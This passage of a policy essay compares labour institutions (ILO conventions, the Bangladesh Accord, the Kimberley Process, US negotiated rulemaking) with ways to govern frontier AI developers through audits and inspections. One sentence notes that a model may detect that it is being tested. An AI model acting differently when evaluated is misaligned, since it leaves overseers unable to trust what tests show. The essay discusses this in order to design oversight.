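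AI workers' leverage may shrink as AI systems do more of the research. A strike by every human researcher would halt half of a developer's research if AI systems did the other half, but only 5% if they did 95%. The loss would be larger if the AI systems couldn't continue without the remaining human work, such as deciding which experiments to run. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance by people, so their owners couldn't withstand a strike.

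Alexander warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and organisers at DeepMind want to unionise before the company can claim that AI could replace them. A contract that relies on the threat of another strike would weaken as automation advances. Staff who bargain now would do better to ask for rights that other people can enforce later, such as arbitration, or regular access for an outside auditor the company cannot dismiss.

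## What does a century of labour negotiation show?

Unions and employers help write international law through the International Labour Organization (ILO), now a United Nations agency. *The International Labour Organization (ILO)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes it as the only intergovernmental organisation that gives private citizens the same voting rights as governments. Developers and civil society would need similar rights to negotiate global AI rules as equals of governments.

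### How the ILO makes a treaty

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four voting delegates to a yearly conference in Geneva: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. They vote as individuals, and worker and employer delegates sometimes vote against their own government, according to Covalence's *International Labour Conference*. If everyone votes, governments cast half the votes, and employers and workers cast a quarter each.

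The ILO calls its treaties conventions. Most go through six steps:

1. The Governing Body, which has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, puts a subject on the conference's agenda.
2. ILO staff compare national laws and send drafts to governments, employers and unions for comment.
3. A committee of all three groups discusses the text at one year's conference, and another finishes it the next year.
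4. The full conference votes. Adoption takes two-thirds of the votes cast.
5. Every member state, including those that voted no, must put the text before its parliament or other responsible authority within a year, or 18 months at most.
6. Each state decides whether to ratify. If it does, it must apply the convention and report regularly on how it does so.

Under the two-thirds rule, neither employers nor workers can veto a text alone. If every employer voted no, the workers and five-sixths of the governments could still adopt it, since 25% + ⅚ × 50% is exactly two-thirds. But the employers could block it by winning over just more than a sixth of the governments. Employers can also block a text by abstaining, because the vote may then fall short of a quorum. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing fell one vote short after most employers abstained, and the conference did not adopt a new version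 until 2007.

Employers and workers vote on the text, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An employers' delegate takes on no legal duty by voting yes, but if their country ratifies, they must obey the national law that follows even if they voted no. An AI treaty made this way would let developers help write the rules, but they could not stay out by not signing, the way Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

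Once a state has ratified an ILO convention, a union or employers' organisation can formally object that the state is breaking it. Other ratifying states and any conference delegate can file a complaint, according to IndustriALL's *The role of the ILO*. The Governing Body may then appoint a commission of inquiry. If the state ignores the commission's recommendations, the conference can call for further action, but it has done so only against Myanmar and Belarus. ILO conventions are binding, but the ILO can rarely penalise a violator. Enforcement mostly depends on national inspectors and courts.

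### The convention on platform work

The ILO's newest convention covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. It also deals with automated management, because software often assigns these workers' jobs, sets their pay and closes their accounts.

The talks began in October 2022 with a meeting of experts that ended without conclusions after employers walked out late at night, writes Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights group. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023 despite employers' objections. In June 2025 delegates voted by 1,480 to 1,064 to draft a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. The totals are large because committee votes are weighted to give the three groups equal power. But delegates got through only about 15% of the text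 that year, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*.

On June 12, 2026, after two more weeks of argument, the conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193) by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). Since there were so few votes against it, most of the employers who voted probably supported it.

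Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), ratifying states must make platforms tell workers and their representatives how automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. If software closes a driver's account, the driver can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must provide "appropriate human involvement". In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) calls these the first express rights concerning automated systems at work in a binding international labour treaty.

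The unions gave up a good deal to reach the adopted text. An article in Labour Review, by an adviser to an Indian federation of app-based transport workers, compares that text with earlier drafts and union demands.

| Subject | Earlier draft or union demand | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an employee | Decide "primarily" by the facts of the work | Decide "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements" |
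| Pay | An adequate wage, extended to the self-employed | The minimum wage for employees; states must only consider extending it |
| Software and union rights | Platforms must not use software to infringe union rights | States must take "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible use |
| Challenges to automated decisions | Human review, with a role for unions | Human involvement, at the individual worker's request |
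| Which country's law applies | The country where the work takes place | "Preferably" that country |

Some of these losses may turn out to be small. Vogt points out that the French and Spanish versions, which have equal authority, still use a word meaning "primarily". The convention does not require states to presume that platform workers are employees, but Vogt thinks they will struggle to classify workers correctly without that presumption. National courts and the ILO's supervisors will have to settle such questions.

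Employers argued that regulating technology was outside the ILO's mandate, and the US government supported them, according to *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) by Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group. The employers lost that argument but won a clause requiring states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Derechos Digitales fears that companies will use the clause to keep their algorithms secret. AI developers would probably want the same protection for their models. A safer clause would keep the information from competitors but let inspectors see it.

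The delegates ran out of time for the recommendation, which was supposed to give more detailed guidance, and put it off for two or three years. The World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) quotes the group's president as saying that the employment agencies it represents could be "reasonably satisfied" with the result.

Even in this three-sided forum, employers and workers negotiated some of the most important terms by themselves. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' group, reports that their spokespeople agreed the articles on account closures, responsible use of software and review of the software's decisions in private, with only the committee's chair present. Governments had less opportunity to put their views on record. Private talks may have saved the convention, but an AI negotiation that worked this way would need to give everyone else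 time to read the result before voting.

The convention will come into force a year after two states ratify it. If the second ratification came in January 2027, the convention would take effect in January 2028, more than five years after the experts first met. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. But the convention would then be hard to leave. States cannot withdraw during its first ten years in force, and a withdrawal takes effect only after another year, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord can abandon it at any time.

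### Who decides what a convention means?

Employers and workers at the ILO have argued for decades over whether its 1948 convention on freedom of association, No. 87, protects the right to strike. The convention lets unions organise their "activities" but never mentions strikes. A committee of independent experts that reviews states' reports gradually came to the view that the convention does protect strikes, and fully adopted it in 1992.

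Employers have challenged this interpretation since 1989. They argue that the states never agreed to a right to strike and that the experts have no authority to interpret the convention. In 2012 the dispute stopped a large part of the ILO's supervision. Each year a committee of governments, employers and workers picks the most serious cases from the experts' report and questions the governments concerned. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case involving the right to strike, the two sides could not agree on a list, and the committee examined no cases. It has since resumed its work, but its conclusions on No. 87 have left out the right to strike.

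After further talks failed, the Governing Body voted in November 2023 to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Employers and many governments had wanted to keep negotiating, according to the IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*. The employers' organisation said it accepted that a right to strike exists but wanted the three sides to define its limits.

On May 21, 2026, the International Court of Justice decided by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The majority reasoned in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of a union's "activities", and found support in the views of the ILO's supervisors. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented and called the opinion "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected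 under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). The opinion is not binding and leaves open when workers may strike and what limits a state may set, so the employers' main concern remains unresolved.

One participant in the case had warned that a ruling would endanger negotiation within the ILO. The Court replied that it could not speculate about this, and that the parties had already made sustained efforts to settle the matter themselves. Three weeks later the conference adopted the platform convention by a large majority, so the ruling did not end cooperation.

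The ILO's constitution had always allowed the organization to take such disputes to an international court, but it had only once before asked a court to interpret a convention. An AI agreement could avoid a similar delay by letting any party ask for a ruling within a fixed time. It should also let an independent body choose which breaches to examine. If developers had to approve the list, they could block an investigation without having to defend their conduct.

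### Ships from countries that did not sign

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country's law mostly governs working conditions on board. A state that protects sailors well may therefore lose ships to one that doesn't. The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 deals with this by giving ports of call a role in enforcement.

The convention sets standards for sailors' pay, rest, food, cabins and medical care. Ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that sail internationally must carry a certificate showing that their home state has inspected them. Port inspectors normally accept the certificate, but they look more closely if it is missing, if they see signs of a problem or if a sailor complains. They can hold a ship in port if conditions are clearly dangerous to the crew or if the owner has seriously or repeatedly broken the rules.

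States that have ratified the convention may not treat ships from states that haven't more favourably than ships from those that have. A ship from a non-ratifying country that calls at Rotterdam has no certificate, so it is likely to face a longer inspection than its competitors, and every day in port costs its owner money. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard offers American ships voluntary inspections and a document they can show in foreign ports. American shipowners therefore still have a reason to meet the standards.

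The negotiators also made it safer for states to ratify early, because the convention could come into force only a year after at least 30 states with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it. The thirtieth state ratified in August 2012, so the convention took effect in August 2013. The negotiators made the convention easier to update, too. A committee of governments, shipowners and sailors can propose changes to the detailed rules, and once the conference approves them, they take effect unless enough ratifying states object within about two years. Frontier AI laws that rely on a fixed computation threshold could use a faster version of this procedure.

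Port inspections work because the owner wants the ship back, so they do less to help sailors whose owner has run out of money and abandoned the ship. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted 312 abandoned ships in 2024, more than a decade after the Maritime Labour Convention came into force. Since 2017 shipowners have had to carry insurance that pays for abandoned sailors' food, journey home and up to four months' wages, but owners who ignore the convention may also let the insurance lapse.

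Governments could similarly apply safety rules to every AI model sold in their territory, wherever its developer is based. But inspecting models across borders would be harder than inspecting ships, because a ship has to enter a port to earn money there, while a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it abroad.

### When the EU declines to turn an agreement into law

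Under the EU procedure that produced the parental leave directive, the European Commission must consult unions and employers twice when it plans a law on working conditions. The unions and employers can negotiate their own agreement instead. If they reach one, they can ask the Commission to propose it to the Council, where national governments adopt or reject it.

In April 2015 the European Commission consulted unions and employers on workers' rights to information and consultation. That December, unions and employers in central government agreed to extend these rights to civil servants, and asked the Commission to propose their agreement as a directive. The Commission refused in March 2018, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is not obliged to follow up an agreement*.

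EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, argued in court that if the signatories were representative and the agreement was lawful, the Commission had to propose it and let governments decide. Union Syndicale's *Damaging ruling for EU social partner agreements* calls the Commission's refusal unprecedented after 25 years of practice. But the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled against EPSU in September 2021. Its *Judgment in Case C-928/19 P EPSU v Commission* (2021) confirmed that the Commission may decide whether a proposal is appropriate.

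That discretion is reasonable because the Commission is supposed to act in the interest of the whole EU, and two private parties might agree on something that suits them at everyone else's expense. But the ruling weakens future negotiations. A union that gives up a demand in return for a law may end up with neither, and an employer that dislikes the agreement can sign it and hope the Commission rejects it. Carré and Steiert, in *Social Europe without Social Dialogue*, expect the ruling to leave such negotiations with a limited role in EU social policy.

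A government that asked developers and civil society to negotiate AI rules could reduce this risk by stating its conditions in advance. It might promise to submit any agreement that met them to the legislature within three months, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Legislators could still reject the agreement, but the parties would know what conditions it had to meet and what the government would do if it met them.

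### Do labour conventions change anything?

Some conventions have nearly universal support. All 187 ILO members have ratified the one on the worst forms of child labour, and 157 have ratified No. 87, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In contrast, the conference adopted a convention in 1996 on people who work from home, such as garment workers paid by the piece, and fewer than 20 states have ratified it since. Most employers abstained from the vote. Winning that vote without most employers' support was apparently much easier than persuading governments to ratify the convention, though home workers also have unusually weak unions to campaign for them.

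Ratification is a poor guide to what happens at work. Vogt and Mehta, in *Breathing New Life Into Organized Labor*, cite an International Trade Union Confederation index in which 87% of 121 countries, or about 105, restricted the right to strike in 2026. Only 30 ILO members have not ratified No. 87, so at least about 75 of the countries restricting strikes must have ratified it. The confederation represents unions and may count restrictions that employers consider reasonable, but the gap between ratification and practice is still large.

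Studies of the effects of ratification have had mixed, mostly discouraging results. Bernhard Boockmann (2010) found no evidence that ratifying the ILO's main convention on a minimum working age reduced child labour. Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton (2017) found that countries that had ratified core ILO conventions tended to have weaker workers' rights in practice, and suggested that governments may ratify to improve their image. But David Strang and Patricia Chang (1993) found that ratifying ILO conventions on social security was associated with higher welfare spending in rich countries.

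None of these studies is an experiment. Governments choose whether to ratify, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that also affect workers. Conventions may help workers in ways that ratification figures don't measure, for example when a union cites one in court or a government copies part of one into its own law. Still, an AI treaty with many signatures and no inspectors could easily leave developers' behaviour unchanged.

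### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

The ILO's founders faced a problem much like the AI race. A country that raised its labour standards alone risked losing trade to countries with lower ones, just as a developer that delays a model alone risks losing customers. Vogt and Mehta think that shared minimum standards restrained this competition for about thirty years after the Second World War, though mostly for people with formal jobs in industrial countries.

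The balance of power between an employer and its workers is very different from that between an AI developer and a consumer group. The employer needs labour and the workers need wages, so if talks break down and the workers strike, both sides lose money every day and have a reason to resume talks. They will also negotiate again in a year or two, when a side that cheated will face the consequences. A developer that walks out of talks with a consumer group, by contrast, can train and sell its models as before.

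Civil society groups can sue, campaign or propose a law to voters, and Common Sense Media's ballot measure did lead OpenAI to negotiate. But each of these takes months or years, and the group may lose. A strike works much faster. AI workers could strike, but they would put their own interests before the public's.

According to Vogt and Mehta, organised workers and the fear of revolution produced the bargain of 1919, and the ILO's constitution only formalised what workers had already won. If they are right, giving civil society a quarter of the votes in an AI forum would not give it the influence that unions once had. Civil society could help pass a strict text that governments then decline to ratify, as happened with the ILO's convention on home work.

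The small number of frontier developers weakens the comparison further. An employers' delegate at the ILO speaks for thousands of companies, and the talks do not depend on most of them. A forum on frontier AI would depend on perhaps a dozen developers for its technical information, and several of the most important are American. The United States has not ratified Convention No. 87, and it voted against the platform convention. If it also stayed out of an AI convention, other countries could regulate what American developers sold in their markets, but not how those developers trained models in the United States.

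A legislature could supply some of the missing pressure by, for example, banning the release of more capable models until developers and civil society had agreed on rules for outside audits. Every day without an agreement would then cost developers money, as a strike costs an employer. But striking workers lose their wages and so have a reason to settle, while a campaign group that wanted a permanent ban would lose nothing by refusing to agree. The legislature would therefore also need to set a deadline, after which it would impose its own audit rules.

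## What do negotiated safety schemes in other industries show?

An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, but in 2013 two international union federations signed a contract directly with clothing brands to make factories in Bangladesh safer. The contract's successors are still in force. A decade earlier, governments, diamond companies and campaigners set up the Kimberley Process to stop rebel armies from selling diamonds. It covers nearly all of the world diamond trade, but its members have argued for years about which diamonds it should stop.

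### The disaster and the draft

On April 23, 2013, cracks opened in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka full of garment factories. Workers raised the alarm, but managers told them the building was safe. It collapsed the next day and killed 1,134 people, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026). Three weeks later, IndustriALL and another union federation, UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with brands that bought clothes there. The first 43 brands came from 13 countries. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) lists H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco among the early signatories and notes that Walmart and Gap were not among them.

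The parties could agree so quickly because they already had a model. Unions and campaigners were negotiating a similar memorandum with brands in 2011. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, Gap contributed to the final wording and then refused to sign. The programme needed four companies to start, but only PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in 2012. The programme still lacked the other two companies after a fire at the Tazreen factory near Dhaka killed at least 112 workers in November 2012.

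### From a blocked exit to an arbitrator

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and repairs for five years. The unions and the brands each chose up to three members of the steering committee that ran the programme, and the ILO supplied a neutral chair. When the members could not agree, they decided by majority vote, so neither side could block a decision that the other side and the chair supported.

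The committee hired a chief safety inspector who did not work for any brand, union or factory. It could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

Suppose an inspector found a wall blocking a factory's fire exit. The Accord laid down what had to happen next:

1. Within two weeks, the inspector sent a written report to the factory's managers, its health and safety committee, any union there and the brands. If the danger was severe and imminent, the inspector warned them immediately.
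2. Within six weeks at most, the inspector published the report, along with any repair plan.
3. The brands required the factory to clear the exit by a fixed date. If it had to close for the work, they required it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.
4. If the factory refused, each signatory that bought from it had to warn it and eventually stop buying.
5. If a brand kept buying anyway, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

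A factory that ignored the inspector could therefore lose its customers, and unions could bring a claim against a brand that ignored the factory. Workers could report dangers confidentially and refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe.

The brands paid for the inspectors in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The Accord was much vaguer about who paid for repairs. It required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs "financially feasible" for their main suppliers, or to help in another way, such as with loans. According to IGC (2025), an economic research centre, in practice the factories had to pay for compliance. The brands also promised to keep their orders from these suppliers at about the previous level for two years, provided the business remained viable. This made it harder for brands to avoid the expense by moving production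 to another country.

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government had seats only on the Accord's advisory board. This prevented owners from voting on inspections of their own factories, but it also gave them little reason to feel that the Accord was theirs. Some owners later brought legal challenges that threatened its ability to operate in Bangladesh.

### Two brands in arbitration

The unions used the arbitration clause against one brand in July 2016 and another that October. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes both cases. The arbitrators spent months on preliminary questions and confirmed only in September 2017 that they could hear the claims. They published basic information about the dispute but kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled, in December 2017 and January 2018, before any hearing on whether they had broken the Accord.

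In the second case, the unions argued that the brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time, according to IndustriALL. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 per factory. It also agreed to pay $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions. IndustriALL still called the settlement one of the largest payments a brand had made to fix hazards in its supply chain.

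The clause worked in that the unions got a large company to pay without any government's help. But because both brands settled, no arbitrator ruled on what "financially feasible" required, and the next union to bring a claim would have to argue the point from scratch. Secrecy also spared the two brands most of the embarrassment.

The first case took 17 months from claim to settlement. The parties had to agree on where to hold the arbitration and who would administer it. The 2018 version of the Accord specified both in advance, and an AI contract should do the same. It should probably also set a deadline for the award, since a developer could release several models in 17 months.

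### Did the factories become safer?

A Bangladeshi manufacturer wrote in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza* that by October 2018 inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed repairs for around 90% of them. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) describes the gains in building safety as dramatic but criticises substantial delays in finishing the work. By the end of August 2026 inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 hazards, more than double the 2018 figure, and average progress on repairs was 81%, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). If 81% of all recorded hazards had been repaired, some 56,000 would remain. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that repairs have slowed, because new factories keep joining and inspectors now check boilers too.

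Bangladesh's public regulators made less progress than the Accord. For *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020) interviewed people in the industry and compared the Accord with the Sustainability Compact, a programme of public reforms that Bangladesh agreed with the European Union and the ILO. They judged the Accord's safety achievements substantial, particularly next to the Compact's.

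The effects on jobs and wages are less clear. Two studies estimated what would have happened without the collapse by building a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other industries or countries that resembled Bangladesh's garment industry beforehand. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, found that working conditions improved and women's wages rose temporarily. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* is much more critical, estimating that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017.

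If the second estimate is even half right, making factories safer put many people out of work. But both studies measure everything that followed the collapse, including the government's 77% increase in the industry's minimum wage in late 2013. Some of the factories that closed were presumably among the most dangerous.

The scheme protects only people whose factory supplies a signatory. In 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka killed at least 16 people, who were trapped behind locked exits. In a notice collected with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*, the organisation that now runs the scheme said that, as far as it knew, no signatory bought from either business.

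### The companies' own alternative

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme in 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and oversaw repairs, as NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* recounts. But no union signed it, so none could take a member company to arbitration.

The Alliance did well anyway. In 2018 it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs, slightly more than the Accord's at about the same time. According to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*, the Alliance's helpline had received more than 233,000 calls from workers at over 1,000 factories and took questions about wages and working hours as well as safety.

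This suggests that the Accord's legal force does not entirely explain its results. Large buyers that threaten to leave can apparently get factories to install fire doors with or without union oversight. But the comparison is imperfect because many factories supplied members of both schemes. The Alliance's companies also knew that journalists and campaigners would compare them with the Accord, and they might have done less if the Accord had not existed.

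The two schemes differed more in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed after five years and handed its work to a local monitoring organisation. When the Accord's contract was about to expire, its unions could press the companies to sign another.

Brands and unions have renegotiated the Bangladesh Accord several times. A second Accord followed in 2018. In June 2020 a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections, and factory owners gained seats on its board alongside brands and unions. The brands' duties to the unions continued until August 2021, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*. By then, talks on a replacement had run three months over. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Accord* warned that without a new contract the companies would be left to monitor themselves. The replacement,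 the International Accord, took effect on September 1, 2021, and a 2023 renewal extended the model to Pakistan.

By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, its highest number yet, which bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The framework renews automatically for another three years, but the agreement that covers inspections in Bangladesh expires on December 31, 2026. At the end of August the parties were still preparing to negotiate an extension. In Pakistan, more than 100 brands had signed up again by early 2026, while four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not, according to IndustriALL (2026). A contract that expires every few years gives the parties a chance to improve it, but it also lets companies leave by not signing again.

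### Certificates for diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries paid for weapons with diamonds. South Africa's government brought diamond-producing states, the industry and civil society groups together in Kimberley in 2000, and their certification scheme began in 2003. The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026) explains that the scheme's central rule requires every shipment of rough diamonds between participating countries to carry a certificate that the stones are conflict-free. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one participant.

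The Kimberley Process is a voluntary agreement with no power to prosecute smugglers, so each participant writes the requirements into its own law and enforces them. The US law, the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, bans imports of rough diamonds that have not gone through the scheme. Participants also may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. Members produce about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds, according to Hindustan Times' *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (2025), so a country that stays out has almost nobody to trade with. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo, which could not explain where its exports came from.

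This is a clever way to give a voluntary text legal force, much like making an audit a condition of selling AI models. But a Kimberley certificate is reliable only if the exporting country's officials tell the truth about their own diamonds, and they are hardest to believe when their country's army profits from the mine.

### A definition that nobody can change

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition does not cover diamonds linked to violence by a government's own forces.

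In 2008 soldiers took control of the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe and killed more than 200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The Kimberley Process, a diamond certification scheme, allowed exports from Marange to resume in November 2011. A month later Global Witness, whose investigations in Angola had helped to create the scheme, left it. It said the scheme had failed to deal with Zimbabwe, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, and that most buyers still could not know whether their diamonds paid for violence. By leaving, Global Witness avoided endorsing certificates it no longer trusted, but it also gave up its voice in the scheme's meetings, where other civil society groups remain.

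Those groups and the industry speak in the meetings as observers, but governments make the decisions. In 2018 civil society, the World Diamond Council (the industry's representative) and Canada jointly proposed a wider definition of conflict diamonds, and other governments resisted it strongly, according to IPIS, a Belgian research institute. In *How to define conflict diamonds?*, Krawitz blames the failure to widen the definition mainly on the rule that all member countries must agree, which can block a reform even when companies and their critics both want it.

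When any participant can block a proposal, agreement becomes less likely as the number of participants grows. If each of 60 participants had a 2% chance of objecting, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. With 12 participants it would be 78%. Governments often object in groups, which somewhat raises the chance of agreement, but one determined opponent can still block a proposal.

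In November 2025 the Kimberley Process's yearly meeting in Dubai failed for the third year running to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025). It also failed to choose the next year's chair, JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reported. The next meeting, in New Delhi, ended on December 4, 2026, without agreement on the definition. Ronnie VanderLinden of the World Diamond Council had told delegates, "We need a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The members did adopt a budget and a funding plan for the secretariat, Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) reports. Ghana takes the chair in 2027.

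The narrow definition also makes the scheme's results look better. According to the scheme, conflict diamonds make up less than 0.1% of world production. The EU's foreign service (EEAS) says in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that Russian diamonds help to fund the war against Ukraine and account for around a third of production. Counting them as conflict diamonds would raise the share more than 300-fold.

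| | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Alliance | Kimberley Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Brands and unions equally, with an ILO chair; majority vote | Companies, without union signatories | Governments, by consensus |
| Who checks | An independent chief inspector | Inspectors working for the Alliance | Each country's own officials |
| What a violator risks | A factory loses orders; a brand faces arbitration | A factory loses orders | Prosecution under national law; a country can lose its right to trade |
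| Can civil society act on a breach? | Yes, the unions can start arbitration | No | It can complain but not vote |

### The review of forty schemes

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit, spent a decade studying bodies in which companies and civil society groups jointly set standards. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined what the standards of forty such bodies covered, how the bodies checked compliance and handled complaints, and what evidence there was of any effect on human rights.

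MSI Integrity's review of multi-stakeholder initiatives concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020). The review found that few schemes gave the people at risk a place on their governing bodies, that their methods often missed abuses, and that victims could seldom get a remedy. MSI Integrity still considered such schemes useful for learning, dialogue and building trust.

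A reply in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* argues against dismissing these schemes too quickly. It opens with the 2020 pandemic, which it says exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. Those weaknesses matter because where governments do not protect people, the alternative to a poor scheme may be no scheme. Bangladesh before 2013 is a fair example.

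The review's criticisms apply more to Kimberley than to the Accord, in which unions held half the committee's ordinary seats and could take a brand to arbitration. For AI, they suggest keeping enforcement separate from any body in which developers, officials and campaigners compare test results. Such a body could be well worth having, as long as no legislature treats it as a substitute for enforcement.

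### Who would play the part of the brands?

Brands under the Accord were disciplining other companies, whereas a developer that signed a pacing agreement would be restraining itself. A brand's payments for inspections were capped at $2.5 million over the five years, and the factories bore much of the cost of repairs. In the earlier example, skipping a test was worth $600 million to a developer, 240 times that cap. Developers are more comparable to the factory owners, who went to court.

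Large customers could play the brands' part instead. Banks, hospitals and government departments might sign a contract with unions and safety groups, promising to buy only from developers that let inspectors in and fix the problems they find. A cloud company could likewise promise to rent computing power only to such developers, which would also affect models that a developer keeps for internal use.

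But a clothing brand could choose among thousands of factories, while a bank that drops one frontier developer has only a handful of others to choose from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, have invested in developers they supply, so they would lose money by cutting those developers off. Customers who agreed together to stop buying might face antitrust claims. Government departments have the best chance of making a threat to stop buying work, because they buy on a large scale.

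### Which AI hazards resemble a blocked exit?

Engineers already knew what makes a building dangerous, so the Accord could refer to existing safety standards. An inspector could return after the deadline and see whether the exit was clear. Tests of what an AI model can do are much less settled, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. The public would learn very little from a repair rate of 81% if inspectors disagreed about what counted as a hazard.

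Some AI hazards resemble building hazards. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, how many people can copy a model's weights, whether anyone reads the alerts at night, and whether the person on call has the authority to stop a run. Ordinary failures like these contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. An AI accord could begin with these checks and publish results within weeks, as the factory inspectors did.

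That would leave out the hardest question, which is whether a model is too dangerous to build even if it is well guarded. The parties could give that question to a technical committee that revises the tests by majority vote. The founders of the Kimberley Process fixed a definition of conflict diamonds that suited the wars of the 1990s and let any government veto a change. A definition written for AI would probably go out of date much sooner.

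### Waiting for a disaster

The Accord's critics and admirers agree that the Rana Plaza collapse made it possible. This is discouraging for AI, because the first disaster on that scale might be irreparable. So far, the attack on Hugging Face has led to a White House accord without penalties.

A disaster alone is not enough, either. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, far more than the Tazreen fire in Bangladesh two months later, but the Accord did not reach Pakistan until 2023. Unlike Pakistan, Bangladesh already had a draft agreement that brands and unions had argued over and two companies had signed.

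AI campaigners and willing developers could prepare in the same way, by writing a contract that takes effect only once, say, four frontier developers have signed. The first to sign would risk little, because it would have no obligations until the others joined. The 2012 memorandum never got its four signatures, but its supporters had an agreement ready to offer when the brands suddenly needed one.

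## What happens when a government has the parties draft the rules?

The unions and brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord wrote its terms themselves. A government can also ask the affected parties to draft a rule, and then issue or endorse the result. American agencies have done this since the 1980s. The European Union used a looser process in 2024 and 2025 to write safety rules for frontier AI. In March 2026, a working group in Colorado reached a deal on AI and discrimination after a two-year stalemate.

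### How an American agency negotiates a rule

An agency normally writes a draft rule by itself, collects public comments and then issues a final version. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, it can first bring together the people the rule will affect and try to agree on a draft with them. Agencies had already experimented with this, and Congress passed the act partly to make clear that they were allowed to, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021), a briefing for Congress.

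Suppose Congress gave a federal agency the power to require outside audits of frontier models. Negotiations over the audit rule would go through six steps:

1. The agency decides whether the subject is suitable. Under the U.S. Code's *5 USC 563*, it considers such things as whether it can identify a limited number of affected interests, whether a balanced committee could negotiate in good faith, and whether talks would cause unreasonable delay.
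2. An impartial convener may help by asking developers, auditors, safety groups and others what worries them and whether they would take part.
3. The agency publishes a proposed list of members. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat.
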